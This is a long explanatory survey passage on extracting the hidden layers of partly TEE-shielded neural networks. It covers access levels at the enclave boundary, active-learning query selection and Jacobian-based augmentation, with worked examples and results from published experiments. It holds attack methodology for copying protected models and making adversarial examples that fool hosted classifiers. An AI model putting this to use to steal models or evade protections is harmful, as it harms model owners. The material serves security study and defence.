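# Choosing queries to train replacements for shielded parts of a neural network

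## What is a shielded network segment, and what can an attacker ask it?

A shielded segment of a neural network is a series of consecutive layers that runs inside secure hardware while the other layers run on an ordinary processor. Researchers have proposed this arrangement for models that ship on phones, cameras, cars and laptops, where the device's user may try to copy the model. The secure hardware hides the segment's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what each layer computes. An attacker who cannot read the weights can still send inputs to the shielded layers, collect the outputs and train a second network to behave the same way, which security researchers call model extraction. The shielded segment is the oracle, meaning the part that answers queries, and the second network is the replacement.

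The number of queries the attacker needs depends heavily on which queries they choose and where in the network they can insert them.

### Why owners shield only part of a network

A model that runs on a device answers quickly and works without a connection, but it sits in storage that the device's owner controls. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) starts from the problem that the owner can read unprotected weights directly and so extract the model with almost no queries.

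The usual remedy is a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor, often called an enclave, whose code and data the rest of the device cannot read, including the operating system. The common ones are Intel SGX, ARM TrustZone and AMD SEV. A TEE can also prove to a remote server which code it is running, so a company can release the key to an encrypted model only to a genuine enclave. According to *TENNOR* (2026), TEEs do not defend against most side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect evidence such as patterns of memory access. Work on splitting networks mostly assumes that these attacks do not occur.

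The main reason not to run the whole network inside the TEE is that it would be very slow. Zhang and colleagues give a slowdown of up to 50 times, citing Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*. Tramèr and Boneh compared an unprotected graphics processor (GPU) with an SGX enclave on a CPU, and the GPU got through at least 50 times as much work. A good part of that gap therefore comes from giving up the GPU rather than from isolation itself. Limited memory made the slowdown worse, because SGX at the time had 128 MB of protected memory and VGG16, a standard image classifier, takes about 550 MB. The smallest devices generally cannot fit the whole network in secure memory at all. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) puts their secure memory in the tens of kilobytes. Newer TEEs have more memory, and some extend to GPUs, but Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point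 out in *Amulet* that most of that hardware serves cloud data centres, not phones or laptops.

The device's GPU is fast, but the owner can read everything on it. As a compromise, a few layers run in the TEE and the rest run on the GPU.

### Front, middle and back

Call the exposed front of the network F, the shielded middle S and the exposed back B. An input x, say a photograph, passes through them in order:

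u = F(x),  v = S(u),  label = the class with the highest score in B(v).

Here u and v are activations, the vectors of numbers that one layer passes to the next. The attacker knows F and B and wants S. The boundary is where u goes in and v comes out. In *DarkneTZ* (2020), a design that shields the last layers of a network, ordinary code writes the activation into a buffer in shared memory and then calls the TEE. *Confidential Deep Learning* (2019) explains that under OP-TEE, a TEE system built on TrustZone, the untrusted operating system allocates such buffers in normal memory. Whoever controls the operating system can therefore read and overwrite the buffer.

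Designs differ in which layers they shield. DarkneTZ leaves B almost empty, while *Serdab* (2020) shields the first layers, so F is empty. *SOTER* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) is the key example, which Zhang and colleagues classify as "shielding intermediate layers".

SOTER splits the network by operator, a single step such as a convolution or a ReLU (the function that replaces negative numbers with zero). An operator may leave the enclave if scaling its input scales its output by the same factor. Convolutions and fully connected layers qualify, as do ReLU and pooling when the factor is positive. During set-up, the enclave sends each eligible operator to the GPU with a default probability of 0.8, except for the first two, which it always keeps.

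Before sending an operator's weights to the GPU, the enclave multiplies them all by a secret number. If a weight is 3 and the secret number is 0.5, the GPU receives 1.5. Given an input of 4, the GPU returns 6, and the enclave divides by 0.5 to get the right answer, 12. When a ReLU inside the enclave follows a scaled layer on the GPU, an attacker could find the secret by comparing the value entering the enclave with the value leaving it, because ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. SOTER prevents this by scaling the enclave's own outputs as well, so the attacker learns only a combination of two secrets.

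VGG19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG16, has 41 eligible operators. The default setting keeps about ten of them inside the enclave on average, scattered through the network in runs of one or two. S can stand for any one of these runs, but the division into F, S and B is an idealisation, because F and B contain other hidden runs and the attacker knows the exposed weights only up to a scale factor. SOTER's latency was between 1.21 and 4.29 times lower than that of MLCapsule, which runs everything in the enclave. On VGG19, SOTER took 45 milliseconds per image, 25 of them in the enclave.

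SOTER returns only the top label to the user. Shen and colleagues do not try to prevent someone from training a replacement on those labels, and they note that no general defence exists beyond authenticating users and limiting the rate of queries. Mao and colleagues also treat such attacks as out of scope. Both designs aim to leave the attacker no better off than someone who can only query the finished model. Whether an attacker can learn more than that at the boundary depends on what they can do there.

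### Five kinds of access

| Level | What the attacker sends | What the attacker reads |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | A natural input | The final label |
| (b) | A natural input | The activations at the boundary, u and v |
| (c) | An activation of the attacker's choosing, in place of u | The boundary output v |
| (d) | An activation of the attacker's choosing, in place of u | The final label only |
| (e) | A shift, added to a hidden value the attacker cannot read | The final output |

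Designers hope to enforce level (a). To check whether this is realistic, Zhang and colleagues examined 24 popular Android apps. All 24 showed users a label and kept the confidence scores internal.

An attacker at level (b) only needs to read the buffer. According to *TBNet* (2024), DarkneTZ returns the shielded layers' activations to the ordinary side of the device, where they end up in plaintext. *Serdab* warns that anyone able to query the model could collect pairs of images and intermediate outputs and use them to recover the weights. The attacker at this level is still limited to the activations that F produces from real photographs.

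At level (c), the attacker can write a vector directly into the buffer, even if no photograph could have produced it. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) assumes an adversary with this access, who can observe, intercept and modify all traffic between the TEE and the GPU. A later section discusses how masks and integrity checks can interfere.

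Level (d) arises when the shielded segment runs to the end of the network or when the TEE disguises its output. The attacker can choose any query but learns very little from each reply. With ten classes, a label carries at most 3.3 bits, whereas a boundary output may contain thousands of numbers.

Level (e) comes from another field and involves no TEE. In cryptographic inference, the model stays on the company's server, and the client and server compute the answer together so that neither sees the other's secrets. *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) and *Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) describe attacks on protocols in which the two sides hold each intermediate value as a pair of shares that add up to it. Suppose the value is −3, the server holds 10 and the client holds −13. The client cannot work out −3 from its share, but it can shift the value by submitting a different share. If it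 submits −8, the value becomes 2, and a ReLU that would have output zero outputs 2 instead. These results show how useful control over intermediate values can be to an attacker, but they are not measurements of a TEE. Unlike this client, a TEE attacker at level (c) can set the value outright and read the result.

### What counts as a successful copy

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sets out goals that later papers, including Chen and Fan's, have adopted. Task accuracy is how often the replacement gives the correct answer on test data. Fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the oracle, right or wrong, on inputs from a stated distribution. Weight recovery means finding the oracle's parameters, either exactly or up to changes that leave its function the same.

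For example, an oracle labels ten photographs of cats and dogs, getting eight right and labeling two dogs as cats. A replacement that gets all ten right has a task accuracy of 100% and a fidelity of 80%. One that repeats all the oracle's answers has a task accuracy of 80% and a fidelity of 100%. An attacker who wants a working product should prefer the accurate replacement, but one who plans to fool the oracle should prefer the faithful one, because an input that fools it is more likely to fool the oracle too.

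Neither score measures whether the copy's weights match the original's. The faithful copy might have a different number of layers. Different weights can also produce the same function. For example, a unit that computes 2·ReLU(3x) gives the same output for every x as one that computes 6·ReLU(x). No query can distinguish the two, so an attacker with only input-output access can at best recover the weights up to such changes.

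Fidelity also depends heavily on the inputs used to measure it. Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker the oracle's training images, from a small clothing dataset called Fashion-MNIST, and the details of how the oracle was trained. Trained with different random seeds, the replacement agreed with the oracle on 93.4% of test images, but on only 67.1% of adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause mistakes, and 60.2% of random noise images. Matching the seeds as well raised agreement on test images only to 93.7%. A replacement for a shielded segment could likewise agree closely with the oracle on activations from real photographs but much less on injected ones, though this may not matter to a thief who only wants the product to work.

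A segment that returns a vector has no label to agree on, so fidelity needs a tolerance. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, call two models f and g (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if

Pr[ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ,

that is, if their outputs differ by more than ε on at most a fraction δ of the set. Their own attack recovers weights directly, and it assumes a lot: a known architecture built from ReLUs, any input the attacker likes, and the complete output in 64-bit precision. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) lists much the same conditions. An app that shows one label does not meet them. An attacker at level (c) comes much closer, with the segment standing in for the whole network.

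### The loop

Most attacks do not solve for weights. They train. The attacker sends a first batch of inputs to the oracle, records the answers and trains the replacement until it reproduces them. The half-trained replacement then helps to decide what to send next, and the cycle repeats until the queries run out. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, write the choice of queries as an optimisation:

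Q = argmax I(Q; M), subject to |Q| ≤ B,

where Q is the set of queries, B the budget and I the information that the answers give about the target M. An attacker who does not know M cannot work out I in advance, so practical methods put a cheaper rule in its place. Active learning picks from a pool of real inputs, typically those on which the replacement is least sure. Jacobian-based augmentation alters inputs the attacker already has, following the replacement's derivatives. Data-free methods train a generator, a further network that makes inputs up.

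When a network is only partly shielded, the attacker can copy F and B and train only a stand-in for S. If v is readable, as at levels (b) and (c), the attacker trains the stand-in to bring its output closer to the recorded v. If only the label comes back, the attacker runs the stand-in's output through B, compares the result with the label and passes the error back through B to the stand-in. Zhang and colleagues followed this general plan in their attacks, building the replacement from whatever the design exposed and then training it on the oracle's answers.

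The training method can matter as much as the choice of queries, which makes published query counts hard to compare. Jagielski and colleagues used 250 queries to extract a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Ordinary training on the answers gave a task accuracy of 53%. MixMatch, which also learns from unlabelled images, reached 88% with the same 250 queries. Ordinary training did not reach 88% even with 4,000 queries.

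### Counting queries

One query is one evaluation of the oracle, but what gets evaluated varies. At levels (a) and (b) it is a full pass of an input through the network. At level (c) it can be a single call to the TEE, without running the front or back. In SOTER, one photograph passes through several hidden runs, so an attacker who reads the boundaries gets an input-output pair for each run and could count this as one query or several. Other papers state the budget as a share of the training data. Zhang and colleagues allow less than 1%, which for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images means fewer than 500 queries. The MixMatch attack would fit, except that it read the oracle's scores and had all 50,000 images without their labels.

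Attacks that recover weights often come with a count per parameter, and this can reverse a ranking.

| Attack | Parameters | Total queries | Queries per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, small network | 210 | about 65,500 | 312 |
| Carlini and colleagues, larger network | 100,480 | about 3 million | 30 |
| Chen and Fan, ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | about 536 million | 45.8 |

Per parameter, the 210-parameter network looks like the most expensive target of the lot. In total it is by far the cheapest. Chen and Fan's attack needs about a seventh as many queries per parameter as that smallest case and roughly 8,000 times as many overall. (The access differs too, so the table does not rank the methods.)

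For an attacker holding a device, the total number of queries matters most because it determines how long the attack takes. At 45 milliseconds per query, SOTER's time for VGG19, 65,500 queries take about 49 minutes and 536 million take about nine months, although Chen and Fan note that their attacker can work on different layers in parallel. The number of queries per parameter is more useful for estimating how the total will grow with a bigger segment, if only the hidden parameters are counted. It means very little for trained replacements. In another experiment, Jagielski and colleagues used about 130,000 queries on an image classifier with 193 million parameters, less than a thousandth of a query per parameter, and recovered none of the weights.

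## How much does careful selection from a pool of real data save?

Suppose an attacker has downloaded 100,000 unlabeled photographs and can send only 10,000 of them to the oracle, which returns a label for each. Choosing which examples to label from a fixed collection is called pool-based active learning. Machine learning researchers developed it long before anyone applied it to extraction, usually with an expensive human annotator as the oracle.

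In the most detailed set of experiments, attackers who chose queries carefully typically needed about 30% fewer than attackers who picked at random, though the savings ranged from 7% to 66%. The pool and the network the attacker trained often made a bigger difference.

### Rules for ranking the pool

*ActiveThief* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) follows the usual loop of querying and retraining, starting from a small random seed. In each round, the attacker runs the current replacement on everything left in the pool, which uses no queries because the attacker owns the replacement. A selection rule ranks the items using the replacement's outputs, and the attacker sends the top k to the oracle. With a budget of 10,000 queries, Pal and colleagues kept 2,000 for a validation set and used 1,000 for the seed, which left 700 for each of ten rounds.

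The oldest of their rules is uncertainty sampling. The replacement gives each item a probability p for every class, and the attacker sends the items with the highest entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is zero when the replacement puts all its probability on one class and highest when it rates every class as equally likely.

With k-center selection, the attacker tries to cover the space evenly. They pick the item in the pool that is farthest from its nearest already-sent item, count it as sent, and repeat until they have picked k items. Pal and colleagues measure distance between the replacement's probability vectors, not between pixels, so two photographs that look nothing alike count as close if the replacement gives them similar probabilities.

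Another approach is to send items near the replacement's decision boundary, where its answer flips from one class to another. Finding the exact distance to the boundary of a deep network is impractical, so Pal and colleagues estimate it with DeepFool, a method originally designed for making adversarial examples. With two classes, let f(x) be positive for one and negative for the other. DeepFool treats the network as linear near x and takes the shortest step that would bring f to zero:

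δ = −f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

If f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and the item is at (3, 4), then f is 20, the gradient is (3, 4) and the step is (−2.4, −3.2), which has length 4. Real networks compute curved functions, so the attacker repeats the step until the class changes and adds the steps together. The attacker then sends the oracle the original photographs that needed the smallest total change and discards the altered copies.

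In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) describe their attack as a special case of pool-based active learning, but one version also uses rewards to choose queries. That version needs a pool already sorted into categories, such as ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The attacker draws a category, sends the oracle a photograph from it and computes a reward from the oracle's answer. The attacker then draws high-reward categories more often.

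One possible reward is the replacement's loss, which measures how far its prediction was from the oracle's. If the oracle labels a photograph "dog" and the replacement had given dog a probability of 0.1, the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. If it had given 0.9, the loss would be about 0.1. This reward guides the attacker by the replacement's mistakes, whereas entropy and DeepFool reflect only its uncertainty. However, the reward applies to a whole category, not a single photograph. Pal and colleagues also objected that an attacker may not have a well-annotated pool.

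Orekondy and colleagues claimed only that this approach improves query efficiency "in certain settings", and found that random photographs alone produced a good replacement. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022), a paper on defences, tested against Knockoff Nets without the adaptive part and described that version's performance as state of the art. The adaptive version was still in use in 2026, when *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* ran it with a loss-based reward as one of its two attacks. A later section covers the use of Knockoff Nets against partly shielded networks.

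### One round on five photographs

Suppose an oracle classifies photographs as cat, dog or ship. The attacker has sent it two photographs, which the replacement now scores as (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.90, 0.05). Five photographs remain in the pool, and the attacker can send two more. Two of these five, A and B, are consecutive frames of the same blurred animal. The DeepFool distances are invented, because real ones depend on the pixels.

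| Photograph | Scores for cat, dog, ship | Entropy | Squared distance to nearest sent photograph | DeepFool distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36, 0.34, 0.30 | 1.0958 | 0.438 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 | 1.0961 | 0.455 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.04, 0.52, 0.44 | 0.830 | 0.297 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.05, 0.10, 0.85 | 0.518 | 1.280 | 2.10 |
| E | 0.88, 0.08, 0.04 | 0.443 | 0.001 | 1.60 |

With either uncertainty sampling or DeepFool, an attacker sends B and A, and so uses two queries on nearly the same picture.

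With k-center, the attacker picks D first, because nothing sent so far resembles it. They add D to the sent photographs and recompute the distances. B is now the farthest away, at 0.455, so they send it too. This avoids the duplicate, but the query on D may be wasted. If D really is an ordinary ship, the answer will only confirm what the replacement already predicted.

Pal and colleagues therefore combined the two methods. The attacker first uses DeepFool to shortlist the photographs nearest the boundary, here four, which removes D, and then applies k-center to the shortlist and picks B. A is then only 0.0002 from a photograph already sent, while C is 0.145 away, so the attacker sends C second.

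### What ActiveThief saved

Pal and colleagues tested these rules on image and text classifiers that returned only a label. For images, the attacker chose from 100,000 ImageNet photographs, with another 20,000 held back for validation. For text, the pool was about 89,000 samples from Wikipedia. These pools were largely unrelated to the data the targets classified, which were handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), German traffic signs (GTSRB), film reviews (MR and IMDB) and news stories (AG News). The replacement had the same architecture as the oracle in the main tests, and budgets ranged from 10,000 to 30,000 queries. An earlier version of the work, *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), also reports attacks on a Fashion-MNIST classifier and a classifier of questions.

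The table compares random selection with k-center, which works for both images and text. The last column is an estimate, linearly interpolated between the budgets that Pal and colleagues tested.

| Target | Fidelity, 30,000 random queries | Fidelity, 30,000 k-center queries | k-center queries needed to match 30,000 random ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 71.6% | 82.9% | about 10,200 |
| IMDB | 79.2% | 82.9% | about 16,100 |
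| AG News | 84.2% | 86.0% | about 20,000 |
| GTSRB | 83.8% | 85.9% | about 20,600 |
| MR | 82.4% | 84.0% | about 21,000 |
| MNIST | 97.4% | 98.0% | about 23,300 |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.8% | 78.3% | about 28,000 |

Fashion-MNIST is the outlier, with the combined rule beating random choice by as much as 13.9 points, at a budget of 20,000 queries. On CIFAR-10 it did worse than random choice at 10,000 queries, with a fidelity of 61.5% against 63.8%.

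The individual figures are noisy. On IMDB, the fidelity from random choice fell from 78.8% with 15,000 queries to 74.7% with 20,000, and there is no obvious reason why extra answers should lower fidelity. A gap of three or four points in a single comparison could therefore be luck. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the overall pattern, since k-center beat random choice in 38 of the 40 combinations of target and budget across the two versions. Uncertainty sampling was less reliable, doing worse than random choice in six of the 20 image experiments.

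The value of this saving depends on the price of a query and how long it takes. If a service charges per answer, cutting the bill by a third is useful. But an attacker who has the device can make 10,000 queries in only seven and a half minutes at SOTER's speed on VGG19. Active learning also requires retraining the replacement in every round, for up to 1,000 passes over the data in ActiveThief, which could easily take longer than the queries it avoids. On such a device, selection is worthwhile mainly if the owner has limited the rate of queries.

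Two other choices in the same experiments mattered more than the selection rule, and the first was the pool. When Pal and colleagues sent 100,000 images of uniform noise to the CIFAR-10 oracle, the replacement's fidelity was 10.6%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. With 10,000 random ImageNet photographs, it was 63.8%. The oracle put most of the noise in a few classes, especially "frog", so the replacement had almost no training examples of the others.

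The form of the oracle's answer also mattered. At 10,000 queries, the best CIFAR-10 replacement rose from 64.2% to 77.3% when the oracle returned its probabilities as well as its top label, which is slightly better than 30,000 random queries achieved with labels alone.

### Selection beside architecture, pretraining and data

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) compared such factors in a single study. They trained three CIFAR-10 classifiers as oracles that returned only labels, and attacked each one with 180 replacements. These covered every combination of three replacement architectures, three pools, five budgets between 1,000 and 45,000 queries, and four ways of choosing queries.

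The first pool was CIFAR-10 itself, so this attacker held images from the oracle's own training set. The second was CINIC-10, a harder set of images with the same ten classes. The third contained images that Oliynyk and colleagues generated with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. They compared choosing queries at random with a version of ActiveThief's combined rule and with two techniques that also send altered images, which the next section covers.

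The next table shows fidelity to one of the oracles, a ResNet-34 trained from scratch. The replacement is a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet unless otherwise noted, and the selection rows show results for the best of the three techniques.

| What changes | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement, with CIFAR-10 as the pool: SimpleNet trained from scratch → pretrained ResNet-18 | 51.0% → 82.5% | 81.1% → 91.0% |
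| Pool: generated images → CIFAR-10 | 66.3% → 82.5% | 73.4% → 91.0% |
| Pool: CINIC-10 → CIFAR-10 | 71.5% → 82.5% | 84.7% → 91.0% |
| Choice from CIFAR-10: random → best technique | 82.5% → 84.2% | 91.0% → 91.9% |
| Choice from CINIC-10: random → best technique | 71.5% → 72.0% | 84.7% → 86.0% |
| Choice from generated images: random → best technique | 66.3% → 68.2% | 73.4% → 78.6% |

With 1,000 queries, a better replacement network added 31 points, while selection added at most two. The first row combines two differences, because SimpleNet had a different architecture and was also the only replacement that started without ImageNet training. Pretraining probably accounts for most of the gain. A pretrained ResNet-34, which is larger than ResNet-18, reached only 78.7% with the same 1,000 queries, so the attacker wasn't limited by network capacity.

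On real photographs, selection added between 0.5 and 1.7 points of fidelity at budgets up to 20,000. This gain is small, but the curve is so flat by then that matching it can still take a fair number of extra queries. By straight-line estimate, an attacker choosing at random would need about 16,600 CIFAR-10 images, or about 14,500 CINIC-10 images, to match the fidelity that the best selection technique reaches with 10,000. Selection would therefore need 40% and 31% fewer images, which is not far from ActiveThief's reduction. These estimates favor selection because they use the best of three techniques, chosen after the fact, and ignore the curve's bend.

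Selection made more difference when the pool consisted of generated images. Active learning changed fidelity by between −2.2 and +5.2 points across the three oracles and four budgets, and it lowered fidelity in three cases, all at 1,000 or 5,000 queries. When the oracle was the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, 10,000 chosen images produced a better replacement than all 45,000 did (78.6% against 77.3%). Many of the generated images were probably too easy to be of much use in training. Replacements trained on 1,000 of them scored over 93% on held-out generated images but only about 66% on real ones.

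Noise affects these comparisons too. Against the pretrained ResNet-34 oracle, the result for random choice from the generated pool fell from 72.1% at 5,000 queries to 70.6% at 10,000 and 69.2% at 20,000. Part of selection's apparent gains of 5.0 and 4.5 points at the two larger budgets therefore comes from the drop in the random baseline.

Oliynyk and colleagues also collected results from 44 earlier papers, which show higher scores since ActiveThief. In 2024, Jindal, Goyal and colleagues used 30,000 label-only queries from unrelated photographs and reached 84.1% fidelity on a CIFAR-10 oracle, compared with 78.4% for ActiveThief. Their attack combined active learning with self-supervised learning, and they trained their own oracle, so better selection cannot account for the whole six-point difference.

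### When selection fails

Early on, when the replacement has learned little, all the rules based on its scores can miss photographs that it misclassifies with high confidence. In the worked example, the replacement gave D an 85% probability of showing a ship. If the oracle's answer would have been "dog", D would be the most useful photograph in the pool. An attacker using entropy would rank it fourth out of five and one using DeepFool would rank it last, whereas random choice would sometimes pick it.

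Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that results were poor at 1,000 and 5,000 queries because the random seed may be too small to train a replacement that can judge images well. Their figures only partly support this. On generated images, active learning helped at both budgets against the ResNet-34 trained from scratch. With CIFAR-10 as the pool, the best technique's largest gain came at 1,000 queries. A small seed may do less harm when its images closely resemble the oracle's training data, because a pretrained replacement can already judge such images reasonably well.

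Choosing queries in batches can waste some of them on near-duplicates. An attacker who retrained after every answer would learn when a similar item was no longer worth sending. One who picks 700 items at once can't adjust between them, and the 700 items nearest a boundary may include many that the replacement confuses for the same reason. In the 2019 version of their work, Pal and colleagues found that adding k-center to DeepFool improved fidelity in 14 of 20 image experiments. Smaller batches can also help. Spreading the same 10,000 queries over 20 rounds instead of ten raised fidelity on Fashion-MNIST from 73.5% to 78.8%, but it barely changed fidelity on CIFAR-10 (64.20% to 64.23%), and it doubles the number of retrainings.

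Careful selection has little room to improve on random queries when the replacement is pretrained. With the CIFAR-10 pool, the pretrained ResNet-18 already agreed with the ResNet-34 oracle on 82.5% of test images after 1,000 random queries, and on 93.4% after 45,000. The oracle was right on 93.6%. The remaining disagreements were mostly on images the oracle got wrong, and replacements learned those wrong answers badly. A ResNet-34 replacement trained on 45,000 images matched 98.4% of the oracle's correct answers but only 21.1% of its wrong ones.

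Someone attacking a partly shielded network starts with even more, since they can copy the exposed layers F and B from the device. These experiments all treated the whole network as hidden. Choosing photographs carefully may help less than it did here if the exposed layers already do much of the network's processing.

The value of selection also depends on how closely the pool resembles the oracle's training data. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) gave attackers different shares of that data and let them fill the rest of their query budget from elsewhere, such as other photographs or random images. On CIFAR-10, adding outside queries improved results by up to 50% for an attacker with 1% of the training data, but by at most 1.4% for an attacker with half of it. They conclude that access to the right data matters more than the policy for choosing queries.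 Their main tests compared sources of data more than ways of ranking one pool, so the results are stronger evidence about the effect of the pool than about selection methods such as k-center or DeepFool.

They also found that with the oracle's own kind of data, replacements performed almost equally well whether they were trained on its full probabilities, its labels alone or the true labels. ActiveThief's 13-point gain from probabilities on CIFAR-10 came from a pool of unrelated photographs, and Shafran and colleagues likewise saw some benefit from probabilities when the attacker had little of the right data and the other queries looked very different from it. A photograph of a building has no correct label among CIFAR-10's ten kinds of animal and vehicle, so the replacement can learn from it only how the oracle spreads its scores.

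## What does Jacobian-based augmentation add to a small set of queries?

Active learning needs a pool of suitable images, but some attackers have only a handful. Jacobian-based augmentation lets them create more queries by altering the images they have. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for an attacker who sees only the labels the target model returns and has none of its training data.

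Jacobian-based augmentation was designed for fooling an oracle, and it does that well on simple tasks such as reading digits. For copying an oracle, it adds far less per query than real images do. In one test on traffic signs, about 2,150 real photographs were as useful as 110,000 queries, almost all of them altered photographs.

### One round of augmentation

The Jacobian of a network is a table of derivatives that gives the rate at which each output changes as each input coordinate changes. If a replacement R sorts 28 × 28 pixel images of digits into ten classes, its Jacobian has ten rows and 784 columns. The row for class c is the gradient ∇R_c(x), where R_c(x) is the probability R assigns to class c for input x.

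The attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker collects a few seed images, for example ten per class, and sends them to the oracle for labels.
2. They train R on all the labelled images they have.
3. For each image x, they take the row of R's Jacobian for the label c that the oracle gave, and move every pixel a small step λ in the direction of that derivative's sign.
4. They send the new images to the oracle, add them to the set with their labels, and go back to step 2.

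If X_t is the set after t rounds, then

X_{t+1} = X_t ∪ { x + λ · sign(∇R_c(x)) : x in X_t }.

Papernot and colleagues used λ = 0.1, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Suppose an image has three pixels, (0.5, 0.2, 0.9), the oracle labels it a 7, and R's derivatives for class 7 are (2.0, −0.3, 0.01). The new image is (0.6, 0.1, 1.0). The third pixel moves as far as the first, even though it hardly affects the score for class 7.

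The idea is that labels are most informative in directions where the output changes quickly. Papernot and colleagues had tried choosing queries with Gaussian noise, but the replacements failed to learn.

Computing the gradient uses no oracle queries, because R is the attacker's own network. One backward pass, as used in training, gives the whole row. Measuring the oracle's gradient by nudging one pixel at a time would take 784 extra queries per image, and the label would rarely change. However, R's gradient can be a bad estimate of the oracle's, especially in the first rounds. An attacker of a partly shielded network can compute the gradient through the real F and B, so only the stand-in for S is a guess.

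Later papers often write the step differently. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) and *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) both use the gradient of the replacement's loss. The loss falls as the probability of the label rises, so every sign reverses and the new image in the example would be (0.4, 0.3, 0.8). This version lowers R's confidence in the 7 and moves the image towards R's decision boundary, whereas the original formula, taken literally, raises R's confidence.

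### How quickly the queries add up

Each round makes one new image from every image in the set, so the set doubles. An attacker who starts with n seeds and keeps the old labels has used n · 2^t queries after t rounds, including the seeds. One hundred seeds become 6,400 queries after six rounds and 102,400 after ten, which would take about 77 minutes at SOTER's speed on VGG19. Harder tasks need more seeds. Papernot and colleagues used 1,000 for traffic signs, and six full rounds from those would take 64,000 queries, more than the 35,000 photographs in the oracle's training set.

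A follow-up paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), introduced a way to limit this growth called reservoir sampling. The attacker doubles the set for the first σ rounds. In each later round they pick κ images at random from the set, each with the same chance, and alter only those. The total becomes

n · 2^σ + κ(t − σ).

With n = 100, σ = 3 and κ = 400, ten rounds use 800 + 2,800 = 3,600 queries. The last column below shows a variant by Juuti and colleagues that quadruples the set each round.

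| Rounds | Doubling | Reservoir sampling | Quadrupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 800 | 800 | 6,400 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 1,600 | 102,400 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 2,000 | 409,600 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 3,600 | about 105 million |

The follow-up paper's other refinement was to reverse the sign of the step every few rounds. Papernot and colleagues suggest that this helps because repeated steps in one direction push pixels out of range. In the example, a second step with the same signs would take the third pixel to 1.1, and the attacker would have to clip it back to 1.0.

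On a digit classifier, the plain method matched 78.0% of the oracle's labels. Reversing the sign raised this to 89.3% for the same number of queries. Combining it with reservoir sampling gave 82.9%, which is better than the plain method with about a twenty-eighth of the queries. Most of the plain method's 102,400 queries therefore taught the replacement very little. (Juuti and colleagues got 95.1% from the plain method with the same number of seeds and queries, so these percentages do not carry over well from one experiment to another.)

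### Fooling the oracle

An adversarial example made with the replacement transfers if it also fools the oracle. Papernot and colleagues tested this on a digit classifier they trained through MetaMind, an online service that kept the model hidden from them. With 150 seeds and six rounds, they trained a replacement that reached 81.2% accuracy, compared with 95.0% for the oracle. They used it to alter 10,000 test images, changing each pixel by up to 0.3, and the oracle misclassified 84.2% of them. When the seeds were 100 digits they drew themselves on a laptop trackpad, the replacement's accuracy was only 67.0%, but the oracle still misclassified 78.7% of the altered images.

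They also attacked digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. After only 800 queries, Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.2% of the altered images and Google's misclassified 88.9%. Amazon's was a logistic regression model, a simple type that is particularly easy to fool.

A mediocre copy can be enough for an attack because the attacker mainly needs its gradients near real images to point in roughly the same direction as the oracle's. On traffic signs, a replacement trained from 500 seeds was 11 points less accurate than two trained from 1,000, but its adversarial examples transferred about as well or better.

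The success rates depend heavily on how much the attacker may change the image. Against another digit classifier, 22% of the examples transferred when pixels could change by 0.25 and 85% when they could change by 0.5. The rates also depend on how the oracle was trained. One oracle trained on adversarial examples with changes of 0.3 misclassified only 1.3% of the attacker's examples with changes of the same size.

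Making the oracle give a particular wrong answer is also much harder than making it give any wrong answer. With 102,400 queries on digits, Juuti and colleagues got the particular wrong answer they wanted 10.6% of the time using the original method and 39.3% using their own.

### Why the new images stay close to the seeds

Each round keeps every image and adds a moved copy of it, so after six rounds each seed has 64 versions, including itself. These versions have been moved between zero and six times, three on average. At λ = 0.1, a version moved three times differs from its seed by at most 0.3 in any pixel.

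That can be a lot of distortion, but it adds little variety. An altered handwritten 7 is still the same 7 under a pattern of noise, and even many steps are unlikely to turn it into a 7 in someone else's handwriting. The replacement learns how small changes to a hundred images affect the oracle's output, which is useful for making adversarial examples but much less useful for classifying new images.

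Many of the 64 versions may also be nearly identical. If retraining did not change R's gradients at all, versions that had taken the same number of steps would be the same image, whichever rounds they had moved in, and there would be only seven different images. Retraining does change the gradients, but perhaps not by much. Juuti and colleagues showed the problem on two-dimensional toy data, where the original method produced no new points after the first step. On digits, they found that agreement with the oracle on uniformly random inputs stopped rising after the sixth round.

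They tried several ways to spread the queries out:

- **Random targets.** The attacker moves an image towards a randomly chosen other class. One image can yield several new ones with different targets, which is how the set can quadruple.
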